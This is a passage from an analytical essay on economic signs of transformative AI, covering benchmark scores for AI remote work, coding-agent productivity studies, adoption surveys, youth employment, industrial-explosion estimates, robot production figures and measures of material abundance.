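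The choice of projects affects scores at least as much as the choice of judges. In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. On APEX-Agents, a set of short tasks from banking, consulting and law, it was 30%. On OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations and mostly involves research and writing, AI matched or beat professionals 74% of the time. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and excludes anything that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three benchmarks the agent gets a fixed set of instructions and is judged on a single delivery, whereas people at work go back and forth with clients and colleagues. They expect that even very high scores would change digital jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking.

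Forecasters also can't easily extend METR's time horizons to this kind of work. In software, AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index the pass rate stays flat or rises slightly as the time a person needed increases. Agents may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes a digital illustration that would take a person hours. A one-month horizon in software would therefore be of little use for predicting when AI could do a day's work in music or architecture.

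Some evidence suggests that AI is improving broadly and fairly smoothly across jobs. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. They looked for "crashing waves", in which AI abruptly masters a narrow group of tasks, and found little sign of them. If that pattern holds, rising scores should give people in an occupation some warning. But the study covers only tasks that a language model can attempt, and a gradual rise in quality can still cause a sudden change in hiring once the work becomes good enough for employers to pay for.

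### From code to finished products

The developers that He and colleagues studied submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month before the target was set and 44.3 in April 2026. This 2.09-fold increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with colleagues' output in the same months, and estimated a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with experience, which is plausible, but the true gain remains quite uncertain.

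The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Still, a pull request is an intermediate product, and customers pay for software they can use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines the effects of AI tools beyond the writing of code. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matches each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

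| Stage of production | Output after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Even the 30% increase in releases may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications has risen in three of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

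Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to weak links, as in Jones and Tonetti's growth model. More code doesn't help much if the same number of people have to review it, combine it and decide what to release. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks across the whole economy. This is some of the best evidence for weak links in an actual production process, but it comes from one industry and leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

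The bottleneck may be temporary. At the company with the doubling target, each reviewer's load doubled, and managers responded largely by letting AI do the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure would not reveal code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years. If automated review proves good enough, the bottleneck will move to whatever people still do, such as deciding which features customers want.

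Gains shrink again when measured across a company and then the whole economy. Suppose that writing code is 40% of the work on a release and AI makes it ten times faster. The team then needs 64% of its former time, so it can release 56% more in the same period. If developers account for a fifth of the company's costs, producing the same output costs the company about 7% less. If such companies make up a quarter of the economy, national costs fall by about 1.8%. Spread over five years, that is less than 0.4% a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes in productivity growth.

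Companies must also spend money on integrating AI with their systems before they save any. Executives accordingly forecast modest effects. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and to cut employment by 0.7%.

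### What adoption surveys count

Yotzov and colleagues also found that 69% of firms use AI. The US Census Bureau's survey found a much lower rate. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that use rose from 17.3% of American businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the beginning of October 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86% adoption in a survey of small-business owners who had taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme.

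These surveys mostly differ in whom they ask. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a large bank as one business each, and most businesses are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux et al., 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share had reached 40.7% by October 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of workers in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

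Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, which would include an accountant using AI to draft an email. The figures before and after the change are not comparable, so a chart that joins them shows a jump that did not happen. A milestone based on this survey would have to specify the exact question.

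Businesses' plans may help predict AI adoption a few months ahead. At the start of 2025, around 9% of businesses planned to be using AI within six months, and according to the Federal Reserve (2026), actual use in June matched that expectation.

None of these figures measures how much work AI does. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the businesses that used AI had fully integrated it into their core operations. If every firm in a country used AI this lightly, adoption would be 100%, but very little work would be automated.

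### Young workers and missing vacancies

The best-known evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from payroll records. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in 2025 and updated it in August 2026. They compare occupations whose tasks AI can largely do or speed up, such as software development, with occupations that it barely affects. In the update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. The researchers found no widespread displacement in the workforce as a whole.

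Such a gap can open without layoffs. If a third of a firm's junior staff leave or win promotion each year, and the firm cuts junior hiring by 30%, it will employ about 17% fewer juniors after two years. The Federal Reserve researchers Soto, Thieu and Allen cite early evidence, from a 2025 paper by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, that AI is affecting young workers through slower hiring. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small businesses were about four times as likely to report skipping a hire because of AI as laying someone off.

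Other economists dispute that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, stopped doing so around the time ChatGPT appeared. A hiring freeze hits young people first because they are the ones looking for a first job. Comparing exposed and unexposed workers within the same firm controls for shocks that affect the whole firm equally, but not for a decision to stop hiring junior programmers in particular. If interest rates and overhiring caused the gap, it should close as hiring recovers, whereas if AI caused it, it should widen as the models improve, including at hospitals and insurers that never overhired.

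Freelance work may react faster, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers said AI was reducing contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level postings there fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, against 19.1% for all postings, and an outside count for 2025 found declines of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. The decline across the whole platform suggests that AI isn't the only cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if clients were using chatbots to do small jobs themselves. Clients can do this even where an agent would fail the Remote Labor Index, because they may prefer a rough poster for free to a professional one for $200. Demand for human work can therefore fall before AI reaches professional quality.

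Some freelancers are benefiting. *Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI published with Upwork in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies have a commercial interest in that finding, but it fits economists' observation that automation often creates new tasks.

Counts of announced layoffs are a poor measure of how much work AI has automated. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 American job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. This is a small part of total job losses, since American employers lay off or dismiss over a million people in an ordinary month. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count excludes jobs that companies never advertised because of AI.

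### The Federal Reserve's sequence

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note of 17 July (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), groups this kind of evidence by the stages in which earlier technologies with uses across the economy tended to develop. Those technologies became more capable and cheaper, then firms invested in them and adopted them, and productivity and employment changed only later. The note proposes public indicators for each stage.

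They track capability and cost through METR's time horizons, the price of computing power and the export prices of Korean memory chips, which AI systems need in large quantities. Cost matters as well as capability at this stage because a firm has to pay to fit AI into its systems and then pay again for each use. They track investment and adoption through spending by the large technology companies, data centre construction, semiconductor production and the Census survey. A marked slowdown in investment could mean that companies had built enough or that they expected less profit than before.

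For the last stage, Soto and colleagues compare productivity in industries more and less exposed to AI, and track youth unemployment, layoffs and job openings. Output per hour has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as finance and information. But it was already growing faster there before generative AI, so the difference is little evidence of AI's effect unless it widens.

They conclude that the evidence fits "a buildout phase rather than the onset of broad-based displacement". Three changes might signal the next stage: a sustained shift in employment among groups exposed to AI, productivity gains that accompany the investment, or a widening productivity gap between more and less exposed industries. Their conclusion seems right for the economy as a whole, but the gap in young people's employment could be an early case of the first change, so the dispute over its cause matters.

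The sequence is useful mainly as a reminder not to expect national productivity to move first. But it is a generalisation from past technologies, and the stages can overlap. For example, freelance postings and junior hiring may fall while most firms have yet to adopt AI. Soto and colleagues also give no thresholds, so their signals are indicators rather than milestones. To turn the productivity gap into a milestone, someone would have to decide in advance how much wider it must become, and for how long.

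### Readings that would count as milestones

The threshold for automating ordinary work has to be high because, in the growth models, automating even half of all tasks falls well short of producing explosive growth. The table lists a proposed interpretation for each kind of automation.

| Measure | Recent evidence | Reading that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 15.8% of projects on the Remote Labor Index | 90% of all paid remote work, weighted by price |
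| Use | 24.6% of American businesses | None |
| Unattended work | No national figure | Human hours needed for a fixed list of tasks halve within five years |
| Job loss | A disputed gap among young workers | Employment of people aged 25 to 54 falls by ten percentage points while output grows |

To measure capability, the test would need a random sample of remote work, including projects that require months of contact with a client. Weighting projects by price would stop hundreds of cheap logos from outweighing one expensive engineering design. Scale Labs already reports the dollars each agent would have earned at the freelancers' original prices, and keeping those prices fixed meets the condition Davidson set for his own measure. The present score of 15.8% is near Davidson's starting point of 20%, but it covers a much narrower range of work than the cognitive tasks he had in mind.

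No level of AI adoption would be a suitable milestone, because even full adoption would be compatible with ordinary growth, just as nearly every business using email is. A ten-point fall in employment outside a recession would be an enormous change, but a singularity could happen without one, since people could move into new work while machines multiplied output. Job losses would also come late.

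Unattended work is the quantity closest to what the growth models require and the one statisticians measure least. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth of 20% a year requires the number of tasks that still need people to halve about every five years. A statistical office could track something similar by choosing a list of tasks in 2026, such as settling a thousand insurance claims or auditing a small company, and recording every few years how many hours of human work each one takes. The hours would have to include supervising the AI and correcting its mistakes. If a thousand claims took 500 hours in 2026 and 250 in 2031, the insurer would have reached the threshold for that task, whether or not it had dismissed anybody. A list that represented the whole economy would also have to include nursing, bricklaying and haulage, where software can do little without robots or driverless vehicles.

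## Automated factories and material abundance

Software alone cannot lay bricks or lift patients, so automating that work depends on how fast people can build robots, and later on how fast robots can build more robots. An industrial explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production, in which automated factories build more automated factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how fast this could happen. The research organisation Forethought published it as a rough note to invite criticism.

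Davidson and Hadshar expect an intelligence explosion to start earlier and move faster than an industrial explosion. Cognitive tasks leave documents and screen recordings that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. AI companies can run millions of copies of a new system as soon as they have trained it, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to manufacture by the million. AI and robotics also improve at different speeds. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years.

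### From human hands to nanotechnology

In the first stage of the explosion, people still do the physical work but AI systems direct it. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI system follow each movement and suggest a better one, while other systems reorganise the factory. This takes little new machinery, so it could spread early. Davidson and Hadshar think it could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume ordinary workers could match the best in their firm, who produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and that this would roughly double output. Better planning could triple it, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers replaced by AI could also double the manual workforce by joining it. Multiplying the three factors gives twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

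The factors probably overlap. Top firms are productive partly because they hire better workers and buy better machines, and more workers also need more tools. Suppose that better and more numerous workers quadruple effective labour while the stock of machines stays the same. If labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, output rises by a factor of 4^0.6, or about 2.3. Tripling that for better planning raises output about sevenfold instead of twelvefold. But even a sevenfold rise over ten years means growth of 21% a year. If the rest of the economy grew as fast, overall growth would pass Nordhaus's threshold while people were still doing nearly all the physical work.

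The second stage begins when robots can do the physical work too. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole could reproduce, although no single robot would copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because people designed existing equipment for human bodies.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines would assemble almost anything. Shrinking the machines could speed up production further, because small things are quicker to build (some bacteria double in hours). Nobody has made a microscopic machine that can build a wide range of products, so this stage is much more speculative than the second.

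### How long a doubling would take

The speed of the second stage depends on how long the stock of robots and factories takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to control it.

They first estimate how quickly manufacturing could reproduce its own factories and equipment. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they used. If all that value took the form of new factories and equipment, the capital stock would double in about two years. Automated factories would pay no wages and could run day and night, and AI managers might make them two to four times as productive. That would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

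The estimate assumes that owners reinvest everything. If they invested only a fifth of output, as in the example for Nordhaus's model, the estimate would rise from two years to ten. Much of the $2.60 is food, medicine and fuel, and a yoghurt factory can't switch to making machine tools. The $5.40 also excludes the mines, power stations and ports that factories depend on, which would have to double as well.

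The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working around the clock would work three times as many hours and, if it worked as well as the best people, would do twice as much per hour. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

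Davidson and Hadshar consider this too fast, because a robot's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost. Companies might spread that cost over ten years, but a robot population that doubled every year would need new factory space for each generation, making that part of the cost about ten times as large. After correcting for this, they estimate one to two years, falling to about a year or less once AI replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price. They give this method less weight than the first.

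In their summary, they estimate an initial doubling time of around a year, but in their appendix, after considering real-world conditions, they conclude that it would be "a few years". Over ten years, doubling every year would multiply the stock by about a thousand, while doubling every three years would multiply it by about ten.

Growth could then accelerate, because producers get better with practice. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many. From studies of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot stock would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and each of the first three takes a year, each of the next three would take six months, and each of the three after that would take three months. The stock would then be 512 times its original size after five years and three months, and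 in theory it would approach infinity as the six-year mark approached.

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to be the first limit on the number of robots. Using 5% of the sunlight that reaches the earth would provide enough power for about 100 trillion robots as efficient as a human body. Extrapolating the learning curves that far gives doubling times of a few hours, which they don't take at face value. They base their limit on doubling speed on animals with brains, since a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. The extrapolation covers a billionfold increase in production, far beyond anything in the history of manufacturing, so it is very weak evidence for any particular speed. The initial doubling time rests on better data, and people can compare it with robot production today.

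### Robots in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots at work in the world's factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories install more than 600,000 a year (IFR, 2026). At 9% annual growth, the stock doubles every eight years, so a doubling in one year would be a very visible change.

Output of other robots is growing faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated output and its recent trend for five types. The last column shows how long a thirtyfold rise would take if each trend continued.

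| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output | Years to grow thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 2.5 |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 4 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 13 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 17 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 40 |

The average doubling time across all types is about three years. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase takes 15 years. It would take five years if the doubling time were one year.

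The supply of gears would limit humanoid production at roughly thirty times its 2025 level. A motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint of a robot needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that trades speed for turning force. The humanoid that Denain and Rivière assume has six planetary reducers, for heavy joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is the thirtyfold increase. Cameras, batteries and wiring are plentiful by comparison.

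The true limit could be lower, because other machines need reducers too and more dexterous robots need more of them. The current version of Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand. But the limit will also rise as reducer production expands. Making reducers requires micrometre precision, rather than the nanometre precision needed for chips, and doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 on current expansion plans, and think it could rise ten- to thirtyfold if demand for robots soared.

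Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid robot shipments in the first nine months of the year, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. The gear limit is about eight times output at the third quarter's pace, so production would reach it after only three more doublings.

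Few of these robots work in factories or warehouses. In *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Counterpoint Research reports that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% greeted or guided customers, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. That means about 4,000 of some 22,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses, while manufacturers worldwide installed around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same period. Denain and Rivière consider the six-month doubling time anomalous for this reason. Demand from amusement parks will not support many more doublings unless the robots become useful.

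Even the total is uncertain. For the same six months, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares Counterpoint's figure with another research firm's figure of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000. These sources may define humanoids differently, and industry bodies have a reason to count generously. A milestone such as a million humanoids a year would need to specify whether toys and wheeled torsos count.

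Falling prices are a more encouraging sign. The research firm IDC found that the average price of a humanoid robot had fallen from $37,000 to $29,600, according to Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*. Davidson and Hadshar's calculation uses a much higher price, $100,000, but for a robot that can do everything a labourer can, which nobody sells yet.

### What would hold up a boom

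Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money was no obstacle. Companies would first need factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and six to nine months seems realistic for a new factory in China. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about twenty times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, but only 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories.

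Wars give some idea of how quickly urgent demand can raise production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once car factories had switched to military work. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, despite unlimited government money. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

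Billions of people do physical work. If each robot did the work of six people, as in the payback calculation, making 10 million robots would add the equivalent of 60 million workers each year. Matching the work of 2 billion people would take more than thirty years unless production kept growing.

These numbers are compatible with a one-year doubling time because Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots. They describe human engineers and factory workers scaling up production, while Davidson and Hadshar describe what happens once machines can do it. The first few million capable robots would come from the slower, human-run process. The useful warning sign is therefore a shift from human to machine labor in robot factories. If the human hours needed to build a robot, including suppliers' hours, were halving every couple of years, that shift would be under way.

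### Could the machines do without people?

Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether production will soon stop involving people. Cotra put the odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years at better than even, while Lee put the chance within twenty years below 10% and the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20% (Cotra and Lee).

He relies mainly on what happened to other robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to watch Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he expected to see them everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere, even though they needed no breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human helpers and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations ten years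 ago, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. After somebody builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects another 10 to 20 years to pass before there are hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to repair.

Cotra replies that humanoid robots already exist and are not very useful mostly because the AI controlling them is poor. If she is right, better AI could make thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hardware is poor as well. A human hand has many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. A motor in a robot's elbow may also wear out within days, while a human body can work for decades.

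Lee's point about repair matters a great deal for Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time. Suppose 100 robots can build 100 more in a year. If each robot lasts ten years, about ten wear out each year and the population grows by 90%. If each lasts two years, about fifty wear out and growth falls to 50%. If each lasts only one year, the population doesn't grow at all. For the population to grow, the average robot must do more than one robot's worth of building before it wears out, and the amount it builds in its lifetime would be a good thing to measure.

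Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the unwritten skill of experienced workers. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable. She also expects AI systems to learn well enough that they could start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error.

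Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether companies would bother to automate fully. Lee doubts that replacing the staff of a chip factory would be hugely profitable, since the machines would not run much faster and most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra points out that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the advanced ones, can supply. Automation would help most by making it possible to open new factories where trained staff are scarce. Her argument seems strong for chip factories but much weaker for their distant suppliers. For example, a mine in Chile that provides one minor ingredient has little reason to automate its last few jobs.

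Those last jobs are Lee's best argument. People climb telephone poles, pull cables through crawl spaces and fix whatever jams, and these jobs are scattered around the world, so a small group of people in one place could not do them. He expects companies to prefer cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and have a person do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the rest, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She also allows that very intelligent AI might skip conventional robots and design microscopic or partly biological machines, and the two disagree about that as well.

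This dispute matters less for material abundance than for self-sufficiency. If people did only 1% of today's physical work and could move to wherever they were needed, the same workforce could support up to a hundred times today's output. Even if an industrial explosion stopped there, it would be the largest economic change in history.

Lee and Cotra would watch some of the same indicators. Lee would look at the number, cost, abilities and repairability of humanoid robots. A rapid rise in their number would count against his view even if their hands stayed poor, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs that clumsy hands could operate. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take that as evidence that people remained essential. Cotra would like graphs of the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids companies make, along with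 tests of general-purpose robotics. If these measures stagnated, she would lengthen her forecast.

Most of all, she wants a map of every step in making and powering AI, showing what machines do at each one and how many people the whole chain still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. By Lee's own standard, this year's surge in robot shipments is limited evidence against him, because he meant robots that companies could use in place of workers, and most of the new ones entertain people or collect data.

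### What would count as abundance

If automated factories multiplied, people would notice goods getting cheaper. Economists have no agreed threshold for material abundance, but it could be measured by real income per person, energy use per person, and the hours of work needed to buy goods.

Real income depends on an uncertain adjustment for inflation. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, describe a thought experiment in which someone with $1,000 can order from either the 1893 or the 1993 catalogue of the American retailer Sears, at that year's prices. According to official price indexes, a dollar in 1893 was worth more than ten in 1993, but many people would hesitate to choose the 1893 catalogue because the later one has video recorders and compact-disc players. Most would like to spend the first few hundred dollars in 1893, when steak cost 50 cents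 a pound, and the rest in 1993, though nobody would choose an 1893 hospital. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that people would put the true rise in the cost of living at a factor of three, five or seven. An error that large would make a threshold such as "ten times today's real income" hard to interpret, and the error is likely to be larger when new products appear faster.

Energy use per person is easier to measure, and it is a good test of whether an industrial explosion is happening, since thousands of times more factories could hardly run on today's power supply. It is a poor measure of how well people live, because machines become more efficient. According to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, a sesame-oil lamp gives about 0.06 lumens (the unit of light) per watt, while the compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 gave 68. A household could therefore have a thousand times more light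 for the same energy.

### The price of light

Measuring prices in hours of work avoids some of these problems, and light is the best-known example. In the 1990s, Nordhaus burned 9 kilograms of wood, then burned a little sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the light from each with a meter (BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes the experiments). He chose light because people want the same thing from a fire, a candle or a bulb, so its price can be compared over thousands of years.

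A modern bulb gives 1,000 lumen-hours of light in about 54 minutes. For people who had to gather wood, producing that much light took around 60 hours of labour. Earning it took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. From 1900 to 1992, the work needed fell by about 8% a year on average.

Official statistics missed nearly all of this. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, an error of almost four percentage points a year. The indexes track the prices of candles and bulbs separately, so they miss the saving when people switch from one to the other. The same could happen with robots. A statistical office that tracked the hourly rates of human cleaners might record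 no change in the price of cleaning in a year when half the population bought cleaning robots.

By 1992, half a second of work bought an hour of light, but this alone did not make people rich or bring general abundance. A typical middle-class urban household spent about 4% of its income on light in 1800 and less than 1% in the 1990s, according to Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018). Baumol's point about shifting spending applies here. If light became free, such a household would gain less than 1% of its income. Cheap light also had indirect benefits, since it let people do more in the evenings and let factories run at night.

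Hours of work would also fail as a unit of price if machines did nearly everything. Wages might fall or jobs might disappear, and a loaf of bread could then take more hours of work to buy than before, even though factories made it for almost nothing. The share of a household's total income spent on a good would be a safer measure, because total income includes income from capital and government payments.

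### What robots cannot make cheap

Manufactured goods are easier to make abundant than land. If a house sells for $400,000 and half of that pays for the land, robots that put up the building for free would cut the price to $200,000. The price might then rise again, because households that had saved money on everything else could bid more for land near good jobs and schools. If incomes and land prices both rose eightfold, a plot would take as large a share of income as before. Robots might help indirectly by building taller, or by making transport cheap enough for people to live farther out, as the car once did. But where planning rules limit how much people may build, construction costs have little effect on house prices.

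Staying alive has become much cheaper in one sense, since a course of penicillin costs little and saves people who would once have died. But a large part of health care spending pays for the time of nurses and carers. That spending would fall only if machines took over their work and patients accepted them, and some patients will want a person however good the machine is. Companionship for old people may be the clearest example of a good that automation can't supply, although the entertainment robots suggest that companies intend to try.

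Some goods can never become abundant because people want them for their scarcity. Only a few houses can have the best view in a city. If everybody became ten times richer, the same few households would probably own them.

### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He thought reaching this threshold would solve the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or at least bring a solution within sight. He assumed there would be no important wars and no important increase in population, but both occurred. Once the problem was solved, he expected people to share the remaining work, perhaps in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly to keep themselves contented.

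The first half of the forecast was fairly accurate. A fourfold rise in a century requires growth of 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1%. Income per person in the United States has grown at roughly 2% a year over the long run, a rate that multiplies income by 6.7 in 96 years. He also expected that within a few decades farming, mining and manufacturing would need only a quarter of the human effort. American farming employed about a fifth of all workers in 1930 and employs under 2% today.

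Full-time work in rich countries still takes 35 to 40 hours a week, more than twice what Keynes expected, and hours stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*. His forecast looks a little better if all adults are counted. With 60% of adults working an average of 35 hours, the average across all adults is 21 hours. That average is lower because people now study for longer and spend more years in retirement, but few people of working age have the life of leisure he described.

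Someone who earns today's average income in 40 hours could, in theory, earn the average income of 1930 in about six. *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality for the gap between that figure and the hours people actually work, since the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. Inequality explains part of the gap, but even workers who missed out on recent gains earn far more than their great-grandparents did, and highly paid people often work the longest hours.

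Keynes gave part of the answer himself when he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by having more than others. He granted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he seems to have underestimated them, as well as how far absolute needs can grow. Bresnahan and Gordon give the example of laundry. Washing machines and new fabrics greatly reduced the time needed to wash a shirt, but people responded by wearing clean clothes more often, so the total saving in labour may have been small. Rent is another obstacle, because a worker who wanted to live on six hours of work a week would need housing as well as clothing at 1930 prices.

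Rich countries crossed Keynes's income threshold, or at least its lower end, through ordinary growth, and most people there don't feel that the economic problem has gone away. Merely reaching an income level is therefore useless as a sign of a singularity. How quickly incomes rise and which goods are tracked matter more.

A better milestone would track the share of income that a fixed list of necessities costs a household in the poorest fifth of the population. The list would include needs that are hard to automate, and would cover food, heating, a flat of a given size within half an hour of a city centre, a common operation, and a year of care for an elderly parent. The milestone would be passed if that share halved within five years. If incomes grew by 2% a year and the cost of the list stayed the same, halving would take 35 years. To halve in five, the share would have to fall by 13% a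 year, which is faster than the price of light fell in the century of the electric bulb. Cheap televisions or free software alone couldn't produce such a fall.

Such a fall would be strong evidence of an industrial explosion, but its absence would be weak evidence against one, because owners of automated factories might use the output for data centres, weapons or more factories and leave little for households. In the first of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations, the stock of factories doubles so quickly because all their output goes into building more factories, which would leave nothing for consumers until the owners chose to slow the expansion.

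## What national economic statistics show

The national accounts would record an industrial explosion even if little of the output went to households, because GDP counts new machines and buildings as well as food and clothes. National statistics also go back decades, so analysts can tell an unusual year from an ordinary one. Their main drawback is that they come out late.

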